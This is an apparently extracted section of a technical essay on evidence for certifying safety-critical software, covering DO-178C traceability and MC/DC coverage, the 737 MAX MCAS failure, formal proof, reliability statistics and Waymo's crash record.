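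Suppose the assessor then finds a line that lowers the braking threshold to 1 second when the outside temperature is below −20 °C, although no requirement mentions temperature. The line may be a sensible correction or a leftover from a winter trial. The assessor will record a finding even if the program has passed every test, because nobody considered this behaviour in the hazard analysis, and testers who work from the requirements had no reason to try the function at −21 °C.

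Under DO-178C, the supplier has to remove code that is there by mistake. If the code turns out to be necessary, the supplier has to write the missing requirement instead and verify the code against it. Deactivated code is code that the supplier included on purpose but does not use in this configuration, such as a routine for cars with a trailer. It may stay if the supplier can show that it will not run by accident.

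A link records only that somebody believed two items belonged together, and it can be wrong. Becker and colleagues introduce a set of example requirements as belonging to their first safety goal, on unintended sideways movement, but the table that follows gives the goal on insufficient braking. This error is harmless in a research report, but in a real project, a tool that checks only whether each requirement has a link would miss it. Such links also depend on a person having written each line for a reason, which is not true of a neural network's weights.

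### What the life-cycle documents add

DO-178C describes 22 kinds of life-cycle data. Not every integrity level needs all of them in full, but together they show how much an assessor cannot learn by running the program:

| Document | What the assessor learns from it |
|---|---|
| Plan for software aspects of certification | The integrity level, and how the supplier proposes to satisfy the standard |
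| Software development plan | The methods and tools the developers intend to use |
| Software verification plan | Who will check what, and how independent they are |
| Configuration management plan | How people approve changes and identify versions |
| Quality assurance plan | Who makes sure that the team follows the other plans |
| Standards for requirements, design and code (3) | Which practices the supplier forbids |
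| Software requirements | What the program should do, including in situations that have never arisen |
| Design description | How the parts depend on one another, and which must stay separate |
| Source code | The programmers' intentions, in a form people can read |
| Executable code and parameter data files (2) | Whether the installed program and its settings are the approved ones |
| Trace data | Why each part of the program exists |
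| Verification cases and procedures | What result the testers expected before the test |
| Verification results | What happened, and which failures needed an explanation |
| Environment configuration index | Which compiler and settings would reproduce the program |
| Software configuration index | Which version of every file went into it |
| Problem reports | Known defects and what the supplier did about them |
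| Configuration and quality assurance records (2) | Whether people kept to the plans |
| Accomplishment summary | Where the supplier departed from the plans, and which problems remain |

ISO 26262 requires much of the same information under other names. It also requires documents produced before software development begins: a definition of the function and its limits, the hazard analysis with its ratings, and safety concepts that turn the safety goals into system requirements.

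### Hazards that nobody analysed

All this evidence depends on the list of hazards. A hazard missing from the list has no safety goal, requirement or test, but the traceability record can still look complete.

A hazard can also be missed because each of two analyses leaves it out. In their analysis of the brakes, Becker and colleagues assumed that requests from other systems, such as automatic emergency braking, were correct. Sini and Violante analysed an emergency braking system but considered only its failure to brake, and explicitly excluded unintended braking. Both limits are reasonable in research meant to demonstrate a method. But if a carmaker divided the work in the same way, the brakes would correctly carry out a false request whose cause nobody had analysed. An assessor therefore has to compare the assumptions in each analysis with the scope of the others.

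### Wrong requirements in the Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, Boeing identified the hazard but misjudged how serious it was. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor measured a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

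Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, found in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that a replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to a stall. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 after a similar sequence, killing 157 people.

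Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". KNKT points out that only those two higher ratings would have required an FMEA and a fault tree, so Boeing did not do a specific fault tree analysis for this hazard. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would react within three seconds and use the trim switches to remove the extra force on the controls. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. The crew of flight 610 never identified it, and near the end of the flight the first officer was pulling on the control column with a force of 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms).

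The simulator trials behind the rating were also too mild. Boeing had originally limited the stabiliser movement to 0.6 degrees and later allowed up to 2.5 degrees at low speed. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after that change, but KNKT found that no trial had included the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and decided that it was no worse than a single activation. The trials also moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that the real crews did.

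A search for programming errors would have missed all this, because MCAS was designed to act on a high sensor reading, and to act again five seconds after the pilots used the trim switches if the reading stayed high. The first two safety issues in the FAA's (2021) review of the aircraft are both design decisions, namely the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands.

KNKT argues that an FMEA could have exposed the dependence on one sensor. It probably would have, but the wrong rating might still have made that dependence look acceptable. Aviation guidance allows a major failure condition about once in 10⁵ flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in 10⁹. If the sensor failed once in 10⁵ hours, a fault tree would have shown the design meeting the target for a major condition and missing the target for a catastrophic one by a factor of 10,000. The more basic mistake was the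 assumption about the pilots. According to the NTSB, that assumption was consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, so Boeing could follow the rules on this point and still reach the wrong rating.

### Documents written afterwards

Suppliers sometimes write the requirements after the code, because the project was late or began as a prototype. They usually do this by reading the program and describing what it does. If a programmer typed 1.2 seconds where the engineers had decided on 1.5, the requirement will specify 1.2 seconds. The code will match it, the tests based on it will pass, and every link in the traceability record will be correct.

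DO-178C allows suppliers to reconstruct missing documents for older software by reverse engineering, and for a product with decades of service there may be no alternative. The assessor then needs something that did not come from the code, such as the original hazard analysis or records of track trials. In a new project, the version history usually shows whether the requirements or the code came first. If all 300 requirements appeared in the week before the assessment, the assessor can treat them as a description of the program, but not as evidence that anyone checked the program against requirements set beforehand.

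## Evidence from testing, code analysis and proof

The supplier has to show that the code meets its requirements. Testers run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the requirements. Analysts examine the code without running it, and can sometimes prove that it behaves correctly for every possible input. Each test covers only one case, but it runs the real program, whereas a proof applies to a mathematical description of the program.

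### Tests at three levels

Testers derive each test from a requirement and write down the expected result before they run it. Under SW-31, the software may request full braking only if the sensors have agreed three times in a row, so one test could supply two agreements at 1.4 seconds, with no full braking as the expected result. Writing tests can also expose a gap in the requirements. Because of the words "only if", a program that never brakes would satisfy SW-31. A tester writing down the expected result for three agreements will notice that another requirement has to state when the software must brake.

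Unit tests run one module by itself. The tester can feed it any sequence of readings, including some that a real radar would produce only once in ten years, so this is the easiest way to test rare cases and error handling. But the tester makes up the inputs, so a unit test cannot show that the radar delivers its distances in metres, or that it delivers them every 20 milliseconds.

Integration tests check that the modules work together, and then that the software works with its hardware. If the radar module measures distance from the front bumper and the laser module measures it from the windscreen, 1.8 metres further back, both could pass their unit tests. But once they are combined, the offset would use up most of the 2-metre tolerance, and the car would often fail to brake for a real pedestrian. Tests on the target computer can also reveal compiler errors and timing problems that do not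 occur on an engineer's workstation.

System tests run the whole car, including its tyres, brakes and sensor mountings. Only these tests can show that the car stops before it hits a dummy. However, the team can do relatively few runs, and each one executes a lot of code but checks little more than where the car stopped. Teamscale's *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?*, a software company's analysis of several applications, found that the bug discovery rate of system tests was as low as 28.5%. Estimating a failure rate requires another kind of testing, with inputs drawn at random from real use.

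### Structural coverage

Under DO-178C, the supplier first checks that every requirement has tests, including tests with abnormal inputs such as a negative distance. Structural coverage comes next. A tool records which parts of the code those same tests ran. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain the three measures that aviation uses:

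- Statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once. Levels A to C require it.
- Decision coverage means that every decision, such as the expression after an `if`, has come out both true and false. Levels A and B require it.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) means that, in addition, every condition in a decision has been both true and false, and has changed the outcome by itself. Only level A requires it.

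A condition is a part of a decision that is simply true or false. Suppose the braking function also strengthens the driver's own braking, so that the program requests full braking if "(close AND approaching fast) OR driver brakes hard". The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Close | Approaching fast | Driver brakes hard | Full braking |
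|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in "close", and the outcome changes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for "approaching fast", and of tests 3 and 4 for "driver brakes hard". The values of the other conditions matter because if the driver were braking hard in tests 1 and 2, the outcome would be "yes" both times, and the tests would not show whether "close" can affect it.

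The weaker measures need fewer tests but miss more errors. Test 1 is enough to run the braking statement. Adding a test with three "no" values gives decision coverage. If the programmer had typed OR instead of AND, both tests would still pass, but tests 2 and 3 would fail.

A decision with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false values, but MC/DC usually needs only *n* + 1 tests. For 36 conditions, that is 37 tests, whereas testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second. Decisions with many conditions are rare. Of the 20,256 logical expressions that Hayhurst and colleagues report in five level A avionics units, about 81% had a single condition and six had more than 20.

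MC/DC still leaves combinations untested. If the programmer had used an exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one side is true, all four tests would pass. But the program would fail to request full braking when the car is close and approaching fast and the driver is braking hard.

The measure also depends on how the programmer arranges the code. The same rule could take two lines:

```
urgent = close && fast;
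if (urgent || driver_hard) request_full_braking();
```

Each line now contains a smaller decision, and three tests give MC/DC for both: (yes, yes, no), (no, yes, yes) and (yes, no, no). In the second test, the driver's braking hides the effect of `close`. If the programmer had left out `close`, all three tests would still pass, even though the car would brake for fast-approaching objects at any distance.

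In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) measured how splitting decisions affects MC/DC in four avionics systems. Tests that achieved MC/DC on code with split decisions reached only 13% to 68% on equivalent code with unsplit decisions. A supplier can therefore make certification cheaper by splitting decisions, but this weakens the tests. The researchers recommend measuring MC/DC on the unsplit version, which an assessor could reasonably ask for.

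### What coverage is evidence of

Measuring coverage is most useful when it reveals code that the tests never ran. Some lines are missed because the testers overlooked a requirement, and others because they don't correspond to any requirement, such as the line that lowers the braking threshold when the temperature is below −20 °C.

The supplier should not just write a test that runs such a line. A tester who takes the expected result from the code will expect a threshold of 1 second at −21 °C, and the program will pass. Coverage will then reach 100% even if no one has considered whether a car should brake later in the cold. Under DO-178C, developers must therefore measure how much of the code the requirements-based tests ran, and cannot substitute tests derived from the code.

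A program can have full test coverage and still be incorrect, because a coverage tool counts a line as run even if the test never checks the result, and it cannot count code that the programmer forgot to write. Coverage is also of little use for a neural network, where processing a single image can run nearly every line.

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, give a good example of what MC/DC can find. They tested about 6,000 lines of code that controlled a satellite's orientation, first with tests based only on the specification and then with extra tests to achieve MC/DC. The first tests left much of the error handling untested. When an extra test simulated a faulty magnetometer, the program crashed.

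The extra work also revealed an outdated variable. It had originally been 1 when the solar panels were open, but the developers later gave each of the four panels its own bit. Parts of the program still checked for 1, so they used the wrong mass distribution once the panels had opened. The effect was too small to notice in the first round of tests.

Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. The study supports coverage analysis in general more than it supports MC/DC, because decision coverage would also have exposed the panel error, and the problem that only MC/DC revealed would not have caused any damage. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which 74% of respondents called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive.

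### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Researchers usually study this question by planting small errors in a program, such as a changed constant or a reversed condition, and counting how many a set of tests detects. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) used this method on 31,000 sets of tests drawn at random from the developers' tests for five large Java programs.

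Test sets with higher coverage generally detected more errors, but they also contained more tests. For Joda Time, a date library, the rank correlation between coverage and detection was at least 0.80 across sets of all sizes but about zero among sets of equal size. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, one measure of the correlation fell from 0.94 across all sizes to between 0.46 and 0.85 among sets of equal size. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that aviation's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily raising quality.

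Their data only weakly support that conclusion because their test sets rarely reached high coverage. DO-178C expects the supplier to account for every gap in coverage, and some earlier studies had found that coverage makes a difference only when it is nearly complete.

Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, also object to the method, because developers rarely pick a fixed number of tests at random. For 231 real faults in Java programs, they instead built sets from existing tests, adding a test only if it increased coverage. On average, these sets detected the faults more often than random sets of the same size.

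Chen and colleagues also show that a low correlation can be misleading. If 91% of random test sets detect a fault, the correlation for that fault cannot exceed 0.56, however closely coverage and detection are related. This argument applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted thousands of planted errors at once. Chen and colleagues also found that when they cut down a test set that detected a fault to just the tests needed for full coverage, it often stopped detecting the fault.

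The most relevant experiment for certification used seven critical systems, including four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins. Gay, Staats and colleagues, in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, had a tool generate tests specifically to achieve MC/DC, and compared them with random tests of equal total length. These are the median shares of planted errors that each kind detected when the researchers checked only the program's outputs:

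| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Space shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Random tests did better than tests generated to satisfy MC/DC on all four avionics systems. The MC/DC tests tended to be very short, so an error often had no time to affect an output. On the other three systems, random tests rarely got deep enough into the program to detect anything. When MC/DC was used only to choose among randomly generated tests, the chosen tests did about as well as other random tests, or at most about 7% better.

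These results support using coverage to check tests derived from the requirements, as DO-178C prescribes, rather than as a target. Automated tools make it tempting to treat coverage as a target because they can reach full coverage without anyone reading a requirement.

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models, mostly from 2025, write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Coverage was useful for comparing the models when they worked from the corrected code, but when they worked from the buggy code, it did not reliably indicate that their tests would find the bug.

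None of these experiments measured failures in service, so they cannot settle whether testing software to MC/DC rather than decision coverage alone makes aircraft safer.

### Examining code without running it

Four methods can find errors that tests miss:

| Method | Input | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Requirements, design or code | Suspected errors, with no guarantee | The reviewers are competent and independent |
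| Static analysis | Source code | With a sound tool, warnings for all possible errors of certain kinds | The tool interprets the language as the compiler does |
| Model checking | A model of the system and a property it should have | Confirmation for every reachable state, or a counterexample | The model matches the system |
| Theorem proving | Code or a design, and an exact specification | A proof for all permitted inputs | The specification, the compiler and the proof checker are correct |

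Reviews give the weakest guarantee but have the widest scope. A reviewer can question whether 1.5 seconds is enough on ice, whereas the other methods only compare the program with what someone has already specified.

Static analysis examines the code for errors such as overflow or division by zero. For the counter of sensor agreements, a tool can show that the value always stays between 0 and 3, so it can never overflow. Without the cap, the tool would warn of an overflow that a test would need 11 minutes to reach. A tool is "sound" if it never misses an error of the kind it covers. The tradeoff is that sound tools raise false alarms, which engineers have to investigate one by one. Many other tools look only for suspicious patterns, so the code may still contain errors even when they give no warnings.

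Some tools also check that a program uses the right physical quantities. *DesCert* labels data with the quantity it represents, so that a tool can report an error if a programmer uses ground speed where the design calls for airspeed. In the braking function, the same technique could distinguish the car's own speed from its closing speed.

Model checking explores every state that a model of the system can reach. The engineers might specify that the software must never request full braking while the gap ahead is growing. Suppose a van 20 metres ahead is pulling away at 5 metres per second. The closing speed is −5 metres per second, so dividing the gap by it gives a time to collision of −4 seconds. That is below the 1.5-second threshold, so the software requests full braking. A model checker would produce this kind of counterexample. Static analysis for overflow and division by zero would not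 detect this fault, and the tests could achieve full MC/DC without including a negative closing speed.

The number of states makes model checking difficult. Ten variables with 100 values each have 10²⁰ combinations, so engineers often simplify the model, and the result then applies to the simplified version. Model checking can start before the code exists. *DesCert*, for example, applies it to the requirements.

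Theorem proving can cover an unlimited number of readings. To prove that the braking function never requests full braking without three consecutive agreements, an engineer could argue as follows:

1. At the start, the counter is 0 and there have been no agreements.
2. Suppose the counter equals the current run of agreements, up to a maximum of 3. If the next reading agrees, both increase by one, up to the maximum. If it disagrees, both return to 0. They are therefore still equal.
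3. The code requests full braking only when the counter is 3, so the last three readings must have agreed.

Software can check every step, but a person often has to find the statement in step 2 that makes the proof work. The proof also assumes that no other part of the program changes the counter.

### Proof in place of unit tests

Airbus has used proof for certification credit, meaning that the authority accepted it for objectives that suppliers normally meet with tests. Jean Souyris and colleagues described the practice in 2009. For part of the A380's software, engineers wrote the low-level requirements of each C function as logical conditions on its inputs and results. They then used a tool called Caveat to prove that the function met those conditions, and the proofs replaced unit tests.

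DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, sets out how to use proofs as certification evidence. The supplier still has to test the software on the target computer, because a proof about source code does not cover the processor or the wiring. A proof also doesn't run the code, so it produces no coverage report to reveal lines that no requirement calls for, and the supplier has to look for them with another kind of analysis. Ferreira and colleagues found that certification has been slow to adopt theorem proving and static analysis.

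### Tool qualification

A faulty compiler or code generator can put an error into the program, and a faulty analysis tool can miss one. Tool qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for a particular use. DO-178C requires it when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies the output.

Tool qualification has five levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. A code generator for level A software needs TQL-1 if nobody checks the code it produces, because its mistakes would end up in the aircraft's software. A coverage tool can only fail to reveal a problem, so TQL-5 is enough. A static analyser needs TQL-4 on level A or B software if the supplier also uses its results to justify skipping another activity, such as certain tests.

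Coverage tools can define the same measure differently. Dupuy and Leveson used three coverage tools on the satellite software. One applied the strict form of MC/DC, in which only one condition may change between two tests. Another applied a looser form, in which other conditions may also change if they cannot affect the outcome. The third did not measure MC/DC. An assessor who reads "100% MC/DC" therefore needs to know which definition the tool applies.

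Evidence from an unqualified tool needs a separate check because the tool's mistakes may leave no trace. If the coverage tool wrongly marked the −20 °C line as run, the report would look just like one from a complete set of tests, and nobody would examine the line. The supplier could compare the result with that of an independently built tool. The tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues contains a five-step method for checking MC/DC by hand. People can review and test generated code as if a programmer had written it. For a proof, a small separate program can check each step, so an error in the much larger program that found the proof does no harm.

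Qualification is expensive, but a supplier can spread the cost over several projects. *DesCert* points out that wider use also gives more chances to find a tool's errors. If a static analyser misses an overflow in a pacemaker, a carmaker that relies on the same version has to recheck its own results.

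## Evidence from operating history and failure statistics

The direct evidence of how often the braking software will fail on the road comes from random tests that imitate real use and from records of the software in service. Both give a count of failures over a number of hours or miles, from which engineers can estimate a failure rate. Tests derived from requirements do not show this rate.

### What failure-free hours can show

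Suppose the software fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). If a test of t hours produced no failures, the rate cannot be very high, because a high rate would make that result unlikely. Setting the chance at 5% gives:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/t

Statisticians call 3/t the 95% upper bound on the rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours the bound is 3 failures per 1,000 hours, which is useless for brakes. A stronger claim needs proportionally more time:

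| Claimed failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is the aviation target for catastrophic failures. All the rows assume no failures during the test. One failure raises the bound from 3/t to about 4.7/t, and two raise it to 6.3/t. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, that the test resembles real use and that somebody notices every failure.

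Statistical testing is more practical for software that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shut-down system, because its reliability is measured per demand rather than per hour. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, the upper limit for SIL 4, requires 30,000 failure-free demands. If each demand took ten seconds, a simulator could run them all in under four days. This helps explain the position of IEC 61508, which, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

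Evidence from simulation depends on the quality of the simulator. Twenty years after their first paper on the subject, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, but pointed out that it was then uncertain whether the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct could be trusted. If a simulator never produces low sun on a wet road, even a billion simulated hours provide no evidence of how the software handles those conditions.

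### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot feasibly show that software meets the reliability targets for life-critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli started from a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Assuming a constant chance of failure per input, they calculated that a test would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before the first failure. That is more than 1.1 million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 of them.

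Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer whose only evidence about the software is t₀ hours of failure-free operation. Under their model of ignorance, the chance of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one tenth. The observer would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

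The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Both papers also examined ways to manage with fewer hours. Suppliers could plot how reliability improves as they remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the team removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the rate a flight-control system would need. By that trend, the team would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

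Testing has diminishing returns because frequent bugs show up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

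One way to reduce failures is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ joint failures per hour. But if the versions always failed on the same inputs, the rate would be 0.0036 per hour, more than 300,000 times higher.

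Testing whether versions fail independently also takes too long. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A team could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the system was several hundred times safer than it is. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard enough that different programmers get them wrong.

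A good development record gives less assurance about the next product than one might expect. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2) for an observer with no other knowledge. After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product misses its target.

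These arguments are convincing against any claim to have measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ before release, but they do not show that the software is unreliable or that other evidence is worthless. Butler and Finelli saw no option except to lower the requirement or give up measuring it. Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the surrounding system so that it does not depend on near-perfect software. As an example, they cite British nuclear guidance that did not allow anyone to assume safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

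Some engineers have since used the arguments to defend standards that don't require a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that defence in 2011. They had earlier described the aviation standard of the time as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They also complained that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what reliability its recommended practices deliver. They denied having set a universal limit such as 10⁻⁴, because what a supplier can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

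### Adding what the assessor already knows

An assessor who has read the hazard analysis and the proofs already knows something about the software's reliability before testing begins. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge, called the prior, with the test results. However, a full prior gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. When a test produces no failures, an unjustified detail in the prior can determine the conclusion.

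In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived the formula for the case used here.

Suppose the supplier of the braking function wants to claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. From the other evidence, the assessor is 90% confident that the function meets a much stricter design goal of 10⁻⁷. The least favourable reading is that the other 10% of the probability belongs to a rate only just above 10⁻⁵, where a bad system is hardest to expose. Imagine 1,000 functions in these proportions, each running for 75,500 hours:

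- Of the 900 good ones, about 893 have no failures.
- Of the 100 bad ones, about 47 have no failures.

A function that gets through without failing is therefore one of 893 good ones among 940, which is 95%. The calculation without a prior needed 300,000 hours, four times as many. The saving depends entirely on the 90%:

| Prior confidence in the design goal | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
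|---|---|
| 90% | 75,500 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 10% | 519,000 |

The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the design goal, however long the test runs, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. It reduces the testing needed to reach moderate targets, but for a target of 10⁻⁹ the assessor would have to be nearly convinced that the software met it before the test began.

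The method also depends on detailed failure records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled a safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. If no failures have occurred, distinguishing between these two types makes no difference. After one failure of a known type, an assessor who can justify only a minimum for the overall failure rate may never regain the required confidence, because a good monitor might almost never fail in that way. If the log records the failure but not its type, the same assessor can regain confidence after a finite number of correct decisions. The less detailed log makes the monitor look better, so an assessor cannot assume that a cautious calculation makes up for missing detail.

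### Proven in use

A product already in service can accumulate far more operating hours than any test. If a million cars with the braking function each drive 300 hours a year, they accumulate three billion hours in ten years. These hours come too late for the first certificate, but they may support certification of the next car that uses the same software. IEC 61508, the railway standard EN 50129 and ISO 26262 all include some form of this "proven in use" argument.

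The three billion hours are evidence only if the carmaker would have learned of the failures. When the function fails to brake and the driver brakes instead, there may be no accident and no complaint. Needless braking is also hard to count. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

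After a software change, the operating record describes an earlier version of the product. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test miles as evidence for a reliability claim only if the software version covered by the claim drove them, and it expects some road testing of every version. Even a small correction warrants this testing, because a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes.

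Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old record can carry over. In their example, a driverless car has completed 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim its supplier wants to make. The supplier then releases a new version:

| Confidence that the new version is at least as safe | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

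At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor's strong prior belief was only about the old version. The same table applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

Software that has worked reliably in one environment can fail in another, as happened on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. Its engineers had reused the inertial reference system of Ariane 4, which had flown successfully for years. One routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the conversion overflowed. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed in the same way. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The routine served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5,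 and the Ariane 4 flights had never tested it at these speeds.

### Driverless cars and injuries

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/t rule to driverless cars. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

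One fleet has now almost covered that distance. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities. The crash counts below follow from the reductions that the company publishes:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
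|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The injury result is strong. With 183 crashes, chance could change the rate by only about 15% either way. The human benchmark is adjusted upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, but Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower without that adjustment. The serious-crash rate is less certain because it rests on only three crashes, but its 95% upper bound is 0.03 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate.

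The results have also been stable. Waymo's earlier study of 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. With nearly five times the mileage, the reductions are 93% and 86%.

Waymo selects and analyses these data itself, although it takes the crashes from mandatory federal reports and publishes the reports' identifiers so that others can check them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made a separate comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles (Carrier Management, 2026). *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

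In the IIHS study, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo had published its mileage.

These studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets. This evidence does not extend to other companies' cars or other kinds of road. Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The totals also combine years of driving, which could obscure a problem in a recent software version that has driven only a small share of the miles.

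### Driverless cars and deaths

Waymo's published table counts deaths together with serious injuries, so any number of the three crashes could have been fatal. The upper bound depends heavily on how many were:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even with no fatal crashes, the bound would be just above the human figure of 1.09. The comparison is also imperfect because the human figure includes deaths on every kind of American road, while Waymo's miles come mainly from city streets.

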